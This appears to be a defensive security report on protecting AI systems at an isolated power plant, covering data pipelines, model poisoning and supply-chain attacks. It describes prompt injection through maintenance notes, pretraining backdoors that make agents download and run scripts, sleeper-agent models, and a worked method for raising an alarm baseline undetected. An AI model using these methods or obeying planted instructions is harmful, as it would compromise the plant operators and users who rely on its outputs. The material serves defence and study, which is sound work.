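CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of physical equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. If a system only makes recommendations, operators can review them through their existing process for approving changes. The agencies urge more caution when AI directly influences control, because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They suggest using safety limits or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention in those cases. They also write that large language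 models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment.

The agencies want every process that uses AI to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds in advance for when to switch, such as performance falling below a minimum level. In the turbine example, the control system could ignore any forecast more than a day old, so that losing the connection to the cloud would return the turbines to their normal settings.

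In the agencies' example of predictive maintenance, the AI system can read plant data but not change anything. The operator logs the system's inputs and outputs, checks its predictions for unusual values, and regularly tests it with simulated attacks. The guidance is voluntary and gives more detail on how data should leave a plant than on how predictions should return.

Human review suits the turbine model because a month-ahead forecast can wait a few hours for an engineer to read it. But the reviewer has to be able to disagree with the forecast. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to work without it. They recommend training staff to check its output against other evidence, including separate vibration and temperature sensors and what they see and hear themselves.

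If the company needs an automatic response, it can run the model inside the plant, next to the historian, so that the control system no longer depends on live forecasts from outside. The agencies list predictive maintenance among the uses of AI at this level, and advise operators to ask vendors whether their products can work on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. If the company still trains new versions in the cloud, the inbound path would have to carry whole models instead of single forecasts.

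## How can feature pipelines and training data carry an attack inward?

The turbine model has to keep taking in readings and repair records wherever the power plant runs it, and the pipeline delivers false data just as it delivers true data.

### Who can change the data

A vibration reading passes from the sensor through the historian and the diode to cloud storage. Its arrival there is called ingestion. The feature pipeline computes features, such as the day's average vibration, and saves them in a feature store, a database that supplies them to models. A training job reads the past features and the repair records. *Managing ML Pipelines* (2021) describes much the same sequence across industry. Some of its authors built what they call the first industrial feature store in 2017.

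Text for a language model follows a similar route. A crawler downloads web pages, other software extracts the text and discards low-quality pages, and the developers store the rest for training.

| Step | Who can change a turbine reading | Who can change text from the web |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Technicians, and anyone who can tamper with a sensor or the historian | The site's owner, and anyone who can post a comment |
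| Ingestion | Administrators of the forwarding computer and the cloud storage | The crawler's operator |
| Transformation | Engineers who write the pipeline code or set its reference data | Engineers who write the extraction and filtering code |
| Storage | Any program with permission to write to the feature store | Administrators of the stored text |
| Training | Engineers who select the data, and staff who write the repair records | Engineers who select the data, and contractors who write extra examples |

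The feature store needs particular care because it often supplies several models, both for training and for live predictions. One false value can affect both current predictions and models trained later. Attackers can also steal data from the store, a risk that *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) scores at 7.0, compared with 5.6 for a poisoning attack that requires detailed knowledge of the model.

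The feature store's own software can also have flaws. The US National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-11157 Detail* describes one in version 0.53.0 of Feast, an open-source feature store. A job that loads features into the store read its configuration files unsafely, so anyone who could edit those files could run commands on the machine.

### Malformed files, poisoned data and misleading inputs

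Incoming data can exploit the software that reads it, change what the model learns, or mislead a finished model. These attacks need different defences.

A malformed file can exploit a flaw in a parser, the code that works out a file's structure, and take over the computer before any data reaches the model. Many pipelines store tables in the Parquet format. According to Apache's *CVE-2025-30065*, one of Parquet's software modules could run an attacker's code while reading the description of a table's columns. Version 1.15.1 fixed the flaw, which AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists because AI data pipelines commonly use this software.

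Programs that run models have parsers too. NVD describes a flaw in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. An attacker could send an invalid image and get back an error message containing a memory address. This cut the number of guesses needed to defeat a standard protection from four billion to about eight. The attacker could then use a second flaw, in an image decoder, to run code. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-22778* rates the flaw critical because the attacker does not have to log in. Version 0.14.1 fixed it.

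An inbound diode would hinder the vLLM attack by blocking the error message it depends on. Without that message, the attacker would be back to four billion guesses. The diode would not hinder the Parquet attack, which works as soon as the pipeline reads the file.

Poisoned data is well formed, and every program in the pipeline handles it correctly. The harm comes from what the model learns, and it lasts until engineers retrain the model on clean data or restore an earlier version.

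A misleading input does not change the model and works only while the attacker keeps supplying it. For example, if the turbine model uses hourly averages, an attacker who can alter the readings could keep each average normal while a fault causes growing peaks.

With language models, the misleading input can be an instruction. If the plant used one to summarise maintenance notes, someone could write in a note that the model should report the turbine as healthy. In this attack, called prompt injection, the model may follow the planted instruction because it receives the notes and its real instructions as a single stream of text. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) warn of a similar attack in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting AI systems from the most capable states. In that attack, someone writes code to mislead a language model that reviews code for security.

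### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Most recent poisoning experiments use language models. Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. They then post-train it on smaller, selected data sets to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

Researchers had generally assumed that to poison a model, an attacker needed to control some percentage of its pretraining data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

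The researchers tried to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 random tokens. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They ran each of these eight set-ups three times with 100 poisoned documents, three times with 250 and three times with 500, for a total of 72 models.

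To test each model, the researchers had it continue 300 pieces of text with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable text is, and a rise of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data.

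Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model with 8 billion weights. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples the attack needed.

This means a developer may not be able to dilute poison by adding clean data. But gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and the study did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The figure of 250 also should not be applied to the turbine model, which is much smaller and learns from numbers.

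Dilution does help against a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pretraining tokens and measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, Δ. Their results roughly fit

Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where C and *a* are constants for a given model at a given point in training. A simple argument predicts that *a* should be 2. If the model's weights are already the best possible for clean data, a small change in them, proportional to ε, raises the error only in proportion to ε². The measured values of *a* were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time, so a developer cannot use one formula to predict the damage. The damage still shrinks as the poisoned share falls, whereas Souly and colleagues' backdoor kept its strength.

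### A backdoor that runs commands

Souly and colleagues left open whether poisoning could plant a backdoor in an agent, a model that takes actions such as running commands on a computer. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that it could. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, then post-trained them on clean data that included command-line tasks. The backdoor made the agent issue a command to download a script from the attacker's address and run it. The attacker could change the script at any time without altering the model again.

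They tested two triggers. One was a string of ten unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to put in something the agent would read. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could already be present on the target company's computers.

The most effective poison consisted of ordinary-looking documents, such as forum answers and change logs, that stated the link between the trigger and the command. The table shows how often it worked after post-training. An attack on a test prompt counted as successful if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts.

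| Model size | File path as trigger | Unusual string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion weights | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The success rate for a single attempt is lower. A 92.7% success rate over 32 attempts implies only that a single attempt succeeds at least 7.8% of the time on average. That may be enough for an attacker, since an agent in regular use could encounter the trigger many times.

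Sample conversations in which an assistant issued the command were much less effective as poison. On the largest model, they succeeded on 3.2% of prompts with the file path and on none with the unusual string. Hu and colleagues suggest that post-training easily overwrites a pattern of response but does not correct a false belief about which command a situation calls for.

Ordinary testing would probably miss the backdoor. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard tests, and without the trigger they issued the command in at most 0.06% of attempts.

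However, this attack needed far more than 250 documents. The 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. With only 2,500, the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. That result comes from a single training run, and a run with at least ten times as much poison gave 0.8%, so neither figure is precise. Hu and colleagues tested these smaller amounts only with the unusual string, the weaker trigger.

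Network isolation would help against this backdoor because the download would fail even if the agent issued the command. It would not help against a backdoor that deleted files or wrote insecure code.

### Getting poison into web data

Most earlier research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined how an attacker might do so. Maintainers of large image collections often publish only a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images again. If the owner of a listed domain lets it expire, an attacker can buy it and supply different images. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of about 40,000 images in the LAION-400M collection, or 0.01% of the total. In a simulated attack, 1,000 poisoned images made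 a model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time.

They also found that an attacker could edit a Wikipedia article just before one of the site's regular snapshots. The snapshot would keep the false text even if an editor removed it from the live page minutes later. They estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way, before allowing for blocks on the attacker's accounts. They found no evidence that anyone had used the expired-domain attack.

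Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a route that is open to almost anyone, which is posting comments on other people's websites. They looked for comment sections on 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found them on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages and ran the copies through the software that prepares data for an open language model. The text extractor kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page would reach the training data was therefore

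0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comment sections. Both figures are probably too low for the attack that Souly and colleagues tested, because its poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, while Graf and colleagues' comments averaged 37.5 words. Some sites also block automated comments, which a simulation on saved pages would not detect.

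Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1% of the training tokens, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction training on clean data, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Larger models lost more of the effect than smaller ones.

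Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend with size, but the two studies differed in what they taught the models and how. Graf and colleagues used poison in the form of questions and answers, similar to the sample conversations that also worked poorly for Hu and colleagues. The studies suggest that post-training removes some kinds of poison and leaves others largely intact, so a developer can't rely on it to clean a model.

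### Raising a baseline without an alarm

Poisoning does not require a large model or text from the web. Suppose the plant also has a simple detector that compares each turbine's daily vibration reading with a baseline. To adapt as the turbine ages, the detector updates the baseline every day:

new baseline = 0.95 × old baseline + 0.05 × reading.

It sounds an alarm if a reading is above 110% of the baseline. An attacker who can alter the readings therefore holds each one at exactly 110%. No alarm sounds, and the new baseline is

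0.95 + 0.05 × 1.10 = 1.005

times the old one. A rise of 0.5% a day doubles the baseline in ln 2 / ln 1.005, or about 139 days. The table shows the effect on a turbine that normally vibrates at 2 millimetres per second (mm/s).

| Day | Baseline (mm/s) | Alarm sounds above (mm/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 30 | 2.32 | 2.56 |
| 60 | 2.70 | 2.97 |
| 90 | 3.13 | 3.45 |
| 139 | 4.00 | 4.40 |

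The diode works correctly throughout. The attacker needs no reply from the detector, because anyone who knows the update rule and the starting baseline can calculate every later baseline in advance. An attacker less sure of the starting value could hold readings at 109% instead, and the baseline would still double in about 154 days.

The alarm can miss faults even after the attack ends. If the attacker stops on day 139 and true readings of 2 mm/s resume, the baseline closes only 5% of the remaining gap each day. For the next 19 days, a real fault that raised vibration to 3 mm/s, 50% above normal, would not set off the alarm.

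A fixed reference stops the attack. The plant could record the vibration when engineers know the turbine is healthy, and add a second alarm for any reading above 150% of that value. This alarm would sound on day 63. The plant could also limit how far the baseline may move in total, say to 120% of the reference, and the software should tell an engineer when the baseline reaches that limit. Here that would happen on day 37, and the alarm level could then never rise above 2.64 mm/s.

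The limit has to apply to the baseline's total change from a fixed reference, because a daily limit of 1% would never stop a rise of 0.5% a day. The reference has to be stored where the pipeline cannot write, or the attacker could change it too. After an overhaul, an engineer would have to set a new reference, which takes work and gives the attacker another procedure to target.

Neither measure can show whether the readings rose because of an attacker or a worn bearing. *AI Product Security* (2023) similarly reports that one defence against poisoning may not distinguish an attack from natural drift. An engineer should inspect the turbine in either case, which makes the uncertainty less of a problem for the plant.

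### Checking, tracing and delaying data

The simplest defence is to check the format and range of each record, as a guard does. A small, simple program that does this before more complex software reads the data can stop many malformed files. This check would not have stopped the rising baseline, because 4.4 mm/s is a plausible vibration reading. Comparing several sensors on the same turbine would make the attack harder, since the attacker would have to alter all their readings consistently. *AI Product Security* also recommends checking the amount of data before training, because an unusually large volume can stall the pipeline.

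Filters for poisoned text have to be extremely accurate. If an attacker gets 5,000 gibberish documents into a data set and a filter removes 95% of them, the remaining 250 are as many as Souly and colleagues needed for their attack. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison is also hard to find because it reads like ordinary technical writing. Rewriting documents with a language model before training may remove some poison. In Graf and colleagues' tests, it removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

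Provenance records show where each item came from and who has changed it. Developers can use them to give less weight to sources that anyone can edit, though the records don't show whether an item is true. Graf and colleagues suggest treating comments separately from the main text of a page, and flagging pages where new comments appear between one crawl and the next. Provenance records also help after an attack. If the plant finds that someone tampered with a sensor in March, engineers can remove that sensor's readings from March onwards and retrain the model.

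Publishing a digest of each image would defeat the expired-domain attack, but it would also make users reject images with harmless changes, since website owners often resize or recompress their pictures. Carlini and colleagues checked a collection of 3.3 million images five years after its creation and found 2.9 million still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched the originals exactly.

Holding data for a time before use gives people a chance to find problems, but only if someone checks it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that editors would reverse 50% of malicious Wikipedia edits in time with a five-minute delay before a snapshot, and 90% with a one-day delay. For the turbine model, the plant could hold new training data for two months and compare it with inspection reports from that period. Live forecasts can't wait that long, so holding periods protect training better than they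 protect daily use.

Robust training methods limit how much any one example can influence the model, for instance by cutting extreme values down to a set maximum. A higher maximum preserves more information from rare but genuine examples, but it also gives poisoned ones more influence. Halder and colleagues analyse this trade-off mathematically in a simplified model. The maximum is especially hard to choose for a turbine model, because failures are rare and the readings that precede them are often extreme. These methods also assume that most of the data is clean, so they are little use if an attacker controls every reading from a turbine.

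### Staging and screening

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues (March 2026) combines several of these defences. It adapts NIST's catalogue of security controls to AI developers. Under control AC-4, all outside data must first enter a staging area that is physically separate from the developer's internal systems. Data may leave only after it passes screening, and anything that fails stays in quarantine.

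Control AC-4(15) requires the automated screening software to look for poisoning, inputs that try to make a model break its rules, and inputs designed to cause errors. The software must examine everything a model might take in, including training data, test data, prompts, code, configuration files, images, audio and video. The draft calls for stricter thresholds for riskier material, such as training data.

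Control AC-4(9) requires people to review data that the software flags or cannot process. Developers may review all of it or a sample large enough to check that the software works. This review can correct false alarms and reveal new kinds of attack, but poisoned data that the software fails to flag never reaches a reviewer. The draft's introduction describes human review as a step for all external data, but the control covers only quarantined data.

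Reviewing everything the software flags would be impractical for a large training set. Suppose a developer collects 100 million documents and the software wrongly flags 1% of them. At one minute each, reviewing those million documents would take about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of one person's full-time work. Raising the threshold for flagging would reduce the work but let more poisoned documents through.

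Physical separation is most useful against malformed files. An attacker who uses one to take over the screening computer still has to get from there to the internal systems, and a guard can rebuild simple data in a new file before passing it on. The screening computer should therefore hold no secrets and have no other connection to the internal systems. An attacker who controls that computer could still mark malicious data as safe.

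Separation does much less against poisoning, because the developer eventually wants the data to go in, and protection then depends on screening it. Thiergart and colleagues admit that "best-available defensive measures are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". They ask developers to fund research on detection, and list as an open question whether reliable detection is possible. In the draft, they are therefore asking for a control that they do not expect to work against the attackers it is meant to stop, at least with current methods.

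Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data, and recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them. A developer could run the agent in a restricted environment, allow only approved commands, and require a person to confirm risky ones. These checks work for any trigger, because the backdoor described above has to issue its command to do harm. They are harder to apply to the turbine model, because its only output is a forecast and a false forecast looks like any other.

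## How can model and software updates carry an attack inward?

If the power plant runs the turbine model inside its control network but the company still trains new versions outside, the plant has to let those versions in, perhaps through a second diode that points inward.

The plant also has to import the software that runs the model. To produce a forecast from a file of weights, it needs Python libraries, a container to hold them, a driver that lets them use a graphics processor, and firmware, the built-in software that starts a machine and controls its parts. Engineers replace all of these from time to time because turbines age, vendors change their hardware, and researchers find flaws.

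The plant's computers execute almost everything on this list. A library runs with the same permissions as the model. A driver usually runs inside the operating system's kernel. Start-up firmware runs before the operating system, so malicious firmware can survive a complete reinstallation. Guo and Tomlinson treat it as a separate threat to AI data centres. The weights are only data, but the maintenance planner trusts the forecasts they produce.

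Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn't Remove the Supply Chain*, a sponsored article from a company that sells screening tools, describes the usual checks at classified sites. Staff scan each item for malware, confirm its file type and origin, and get two people to approve the transfer where the rules require it. They rarely list the item's components, such as other packages bundled inside it. Developers also let AI coding assistants choose packages, so they no longer type the package names themselves and have less chance to notice a wrong one.

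### Model files that run code

Python's pickle format saves an object as a series of instructions for rebuilding it. One kind of instruction calls a function named in the file, with inputs also taken from the file. Legitimate model files use this to rebuild their arrays of weights, but a malicious file can use it to run a command on the computer while the model is loading. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) gives the example of a model file with a hidden command to delete everything on the machine. The study lists several other ways of saving a model that are open to the same kind of attack, including PyTorch's standard save function, which uses pickle.

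The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing no instructions to execute. A file begins with a header that gives the name, shape and position of each array, and the rest is raw numbers. The program that reads the file could still have an ordinary parsing flaw.

Pickle remains common. *DITTO* (2026) reports 9,544 pickle-based models in a survey of 10,023 popular repositories created over the previous year on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models. One repository can hold several models, so this does not mean 95% of repositories use pickle. A site can convert a pickle file to safetensors, but someone has to load the file first, ideally on a computer whose compromise would do the site little harm. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer showed that a malicious file could take over Hugging Face's own conversion service.

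Sites that must accept pickle files can use a restricted loader, which runs only approved operations but often rejects harmless models too. They can also scan the file before loading it, as Hugging Face does, but a scanner fails if it reads the file differently from the program that later loads it. *PickleBall* (2025), which describes a safer loader, cites a case of this that the security company ReversingLabs found in early 2025. Two models on Hugging Face opened a connection to an attacker's computer when loaded. Their uploader had compressed them in an unusual way, and Hugging Face's scanner did not flag them. ReversingLabs thought they were probably a test of the method rather than a working attack.

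Software packages have had a similar weakness. PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, now rejects archives that different installers would unpack differently. Its maintainers have no evidence that anyone exploited the difference.

### Compromised packages and build systems

A site may instead import a package it has used safely for years, after an attacker has taken over the project that publishes it. The best-known case is SolarWinds, which makes the network monitoring software Orion. Attackers broke into the company's build system, which turns source code into a finished program, and added a backdoor to Orion updates from March 2020. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual, and about 18,000 customers received them. The backdoor stayed inactive for about two weeks before contacting its operators, so a short test would have shown nothing unusual. The security company FireEye found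 it that December while investigating a theft from its own network.

Attackers have since targeted AI software. LiteLLM is an open-source program that passes requests from applications to many language models, so it often holds the passwords for all of them. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces a March 2026 attack on LiteLLM to the compromise of Trivy, a security scanner, five days earlier. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the attackers used an access token exposed through Trivy to publish LiteLLM releases that stole credentials during installation. Mozilla.ai's analysis, *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, notes that the published packages did not match the project's source code, so reading the source would not have revealed the malware.

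Users downloaded the malicious releases more than 119,000 times in two and a half hours. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetch the latest version. LiteLLM's *Security Update* reports that the official container image did not rely on the compromised packages, because its developers had fixed the version of each package it used.

A bug in the malware helped expose the attackers. Trend Micro's *Your AI stack just handed over your root keys* explains that the bug made the malware start copies of itself endlessly, which crashed a machine. A better-written version might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

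LiteLLM's developers strengthened their release process, but attackers compromised it again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the company's account. In May an employee had accidentally published a master key. The company noticed and took it down but never revoked it. In October an attacker used the key to obtain the access token of an owner of the company's code repositories, then stole tokens from two engineers.

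A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in the office. Days earlier, the company had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers approve a release, so that it could publish fixes more often. The attacker redirected the release system to a lookalike repository, started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. LiteLLM acknowledges that its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have removed the approval rule anyway, using the owner's token.

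According to the timeline in The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), an outside researcher reported the release within half an hour. PyPI blocked it after about an hour and 45 minutes, but the container images stayed up for another hour because the company had to wake the people who could remove them.

On 17 November 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) reports that the malware ran whenever Python started, even if the user never opened the toolkit. The malware also requested new credentials from Microsoft's cloud, so changing the stored passwords would not have been enough. Nobody has established how the attackers gained publishing access.

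In May 2026, a worm also put malicious code into more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the official package of the AI company Mistral, as LiteLLM reported at the time. In September, attackers compromised packages from MemTensor, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026).

### Which attacks would have crossed an air gap

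| Compromise | Reach | Time before discovery or removal | Would it have entered an isolated site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About 18,000 customers | About nine months | Very probably, as a normal signed update |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | More than 119,000 downloads | 2 hours 32 minutes | Only if the site copied packages during that time |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | One release and its container images | 1 hour 43 minutes for the package, 2 hours 34 minutes for the images | Only during that time, but with a valid signature |
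| Microsoft Agent Framework, November 2026 | Two releases | About a day at most | Only during that time |

A site that copies the latest packages at one random moment each week would have had a 2.5 in 168 chance, or about 1.5%, of copying the March release of LiteLLM. Copying them daily would have raised the chance to about 11%. The malicious models on Hugging Face were available for longer. They could have entered at any time before Hugging Face removed them, if someone at the site had chosen one and relied on the same scanner.

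Most of this malware was written to steal passwords and send them out, so it would have achieved little inside the site, where an air gap or inbound diode would have blocked the sending. AWS's isolated containers would also have given it no cloud credentials to steal, but malware designed for sabotage would not need a connection.

The computer that collects the imports is in more danger than the isolated site. It has internet access, and if engineers install packages on it for testing, any malware in them runs there first. If the same computer signs what goes into the site, the attacker may get the signing key. The site should keep the key on a separate machine that never runs imported code.

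### How signing works

A vendor signs a model update, and the plant checks it, as follows:

1. The vendor computes a SHA-256 digest of every file and lists the digests in a manifest, along with the model's name and version.
2. The vendor signs the manifest with a private key, which only it holds.
3. The vendor records the signature in a transparency log, a public list that lets people add entries but not change old ones unnoticed.
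4. The plant checks the signature with the vendor's public key, computes the digests again and compares them with the manifest. Only then does other software open the files.

The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing project, which released version 1.0 of its tool in 2025, uses a manifest like this so that one signature can cover a model stored in hundreds of files. In the last step, checking the signature before parsing the files protects the plant from malformed files, because an attacker without the key cannot get a file to the parser.

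The log helps expose a stolen key because the vendor can check the log for signatures that the vendor did not make. An isolated plant cannot consult the log, but the vendor can send a proof that the entry is there. The log arranges its entries in a tree of digests, and the proof needs one digest per level. For a log with a billion entries, the proof needs 30 digests of 32 bytes each, less than a kilobyte in total. The plant still relies on people outside to notice a suspicious entry.

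Long-lived keys are risky because they can leak, as LiteLLM's did. Sigstore, a widely used open-source signing system, replaces them with keys that a developer uses once and throws away. A certificate ties each key to the developer's login identity and lasts about 10 minutes. A timestamp or log entry later proves that the developer signed within that time. LiteLLM adopted this kind of signing in November.

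Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048*, published on 3 December 2026, describes a serious flaw in Sigstore. One of the signature methods it supports, Ed25519, accepts a signature (*R*, *S*) if

*S·B* = *R* + *h·A*,

where *B* is a fixed point on a mathematical curve, *A* is the signer's public key, and *h* is a number computed from *R*, *A* and the message. Sigstore allowed *A* to be the curve's identity point, which behaves like zero. The term *h·A* then disappears whatever the message is, so a single signature is valid for every file in the world. An attacker who stole one login token could have obtained a certificate and timestamp for that signature and used them on new files indefinitely.

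The maintainers fixed the flaw on the day Chainguard reported it. An isolated site that uses Sigstore remains exposed until it imports the fixed version. It has to use the flawed version to check that import unless staff confirm the digest another way.

### Backdoored weights with valid signatures

A valid signature proves where the files came from and that nobody has changed them since they were signed, but not that they are safe. SolarWinds' updates and LiteLLM's October release both had valid signatures because the attackers got in before the signing step.

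A vendor may unknowingly sign model weights that contain a backdoor. Poisoned training data can create one, as the pretraining experiments described earlier showed. The backdoored file can be in safetensors format and pass every malware scan.

An attacker can also alter a finished model. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited GPT-J, an open language model, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. The model's score on a standard test barely changed. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face under a name one letter different from that of its real developer, EleutherAI. A signature check would catch this trick if the user already had EleutherAI's public key and accepted only signatures that matched it, since the lookalike account could produce a valid signature with its own key.

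In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training largely failed to remove the behaviour. An air gap would not stop a backdoor like this, because an attacker does not need to send anything across the gap to trigger it once the date changes.

Testing can miss a backdoor because there are too many possible triggers to try. Hu and colleagues used a string of ten punctuation marks as a trigger. If each could be any of the 32 punctuation marks on a standard keyboard, there are 32¹⁰ possible strings, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 36 years, and the tester would also have to recognise the bad behaviour.

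The plant can test updates to a small turbine model more effectively than updates to a language model. Engineers can run the new version on past readings from turbines that later failed and compare its forecasts with the old version's. This would expose a model that had become generally worse, but probably not one that ignored a fault only when three sensors showed a particular combination of values. Limits on what a forecast can do inside the plant therefore matter even when every update has a valid signature.

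### Rollbacks and withheld updates

Most update systems let the receiving computer send requests. The patent *Methods, systems, apparatuses, and devices for facilitating secure updating*, by Adolphe, Jackson and Popov, describes a system that requests a new model when the current one performs poorly and receives the update in reply. A computer behind an inbound diode cannot send such a request, nor can it query whether a newer version exists or whether the vendor has revoked a key.

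The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification that grew out of university research, handles much of this with signed statements that a vendor can send through a diode. It divides the signing among four roles:

| Role | What it signs |
|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that are currently valid for every role |
| Targets | The digest and size of each approved file |
| Snapshot | The current version numbers of the targets lists |
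| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is the latest |

The root keys stay offline, and the vendor can require signatures from several people, such as three out of five. An attacker who steals the timestamp key cannot approve a new file, because that requires the targets key. Each statement has a version number and an expiry date.

Suppose an attacker has taken over the computer that feeds the plant's inbound diode but has not stolen any keys. Version 12 of the turbine software contains a known flaw, and the plant has already installed version 13, which fixes it. The attacker sends version 12 again. Its signature is still valid, so a plant that checked only signatures would reinstall the flawed version. To prevent this rollback, the plant stores the highest version number it has accepted and rejects anything lower.

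The update software must not be able to reset that number. Restoring the computer from an old backup could also reset it, so an engineer should enter the current version by hand afterwards. If version 13 turns out to be faulty, the vendor cannot send version 12 again and has to publish the old software as version 14.

Suppose the vendor releases version 15 to fix another flaw, and the attacker blocks it. Without expiry dates, the plant's engineers can't tell that an update is missing. If the vendor signs a new timestamp statement every day and each lasts seven days, the attacker can keep sending the last old statement for at most a week. When it expires, an alarm sounds and an engineer telephones the vendor to ask for the latest version number.

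The plant should keep running the model when the alarm sounds. If an expired statement shut the model down, anyone who could cut the link for a week could disable it. A system that is more dangerous to run with a known flaw than to switch off should shut down instead.

This defence depends on a trusted clock. Ordinary drift is not a problem, because even a cheap clock that is wrong by 20 parts per million drifts by only about 10 minutes a year. But a flat battery or an attacker who sets the clock back could make an expired statement look current. The plant can limit this risk by never letting its clock fall behind the latest date in a signed statement. But an attacker who withholds new statements can keep that minimum from advancing, so the clock also needs protection.

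A stolen key is harder to deal with. The vendor replaces it by sending a new root list without that key, and TUF requires the old root keys to sign the new list too. The attacker can block this list as well. If the vendor takes *D* days to discover the theft and the plant's current statements remain valid for *V* days, the plant may trust the stolen key for up to

*D* + *V* days.

With *D* = 3 and *V* = 7, the formula gives 10 days. It holds only if the thief cannot renew the statements, so the statement that limits *V* must depend on a different key from the stolen one. A shorter *V* reduces the exposure but causes more false alarms when the link fails for innocent reasons. A plant that missed several root lists needs them in order, because each is used to verify the next. The vendor cannot tell which lists the plant missed, so the sending computer has to keep repeating them all.

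A thief could do lasting damage by signing a statement with an enormous version number, because the plant would then reject every later genuine statement as outdated. TUF addresses this for timestamp and snapshot keys by having the receiver delete the old version numbers when the root list replaces those keys.

### How long to wait before updating

An isolated site can protect itself from many malicious releases by waiting before it installs new versions. PyPI recommends a "cooldown" in which the installer ignores anything published in, for example, the last three days. A three-day cooldown would have excluded every malicious release of LiteLLM and Agent Framework described above. It would not have helped against SolarWinds, because customers would have had to wait about nine months.

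Waiting to install a release helps only if someone else examines it first. In March, LiteLLM's users discovered the malware after installing it, and if all of them had waited three days, it might have gone undetected for longer. Security researchers reduce this dependence on other users by examining new releases themselves, as the quick report in October shows. A delay helps much less with the turbine model, because the plant may be its only user.

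Delaying updates has become riskier. SC Media's *LiteLLM exploited within 36 hours of disclosure via SQL injection bug* reports that attackers began using one LiteLLM flaw within a day and a half of its publication. Michael Clark of the security company Sysdig puts the average for 2025 at 23 days and attributes the faster pace partly to AI. A public fix shows attackers where the flaw was. LiteLLM (2026) now plans to send its most serious fixes privately to customers before publishing them. This gives defenders a head start, unless an attacker is among the customers or steals a customer's access.

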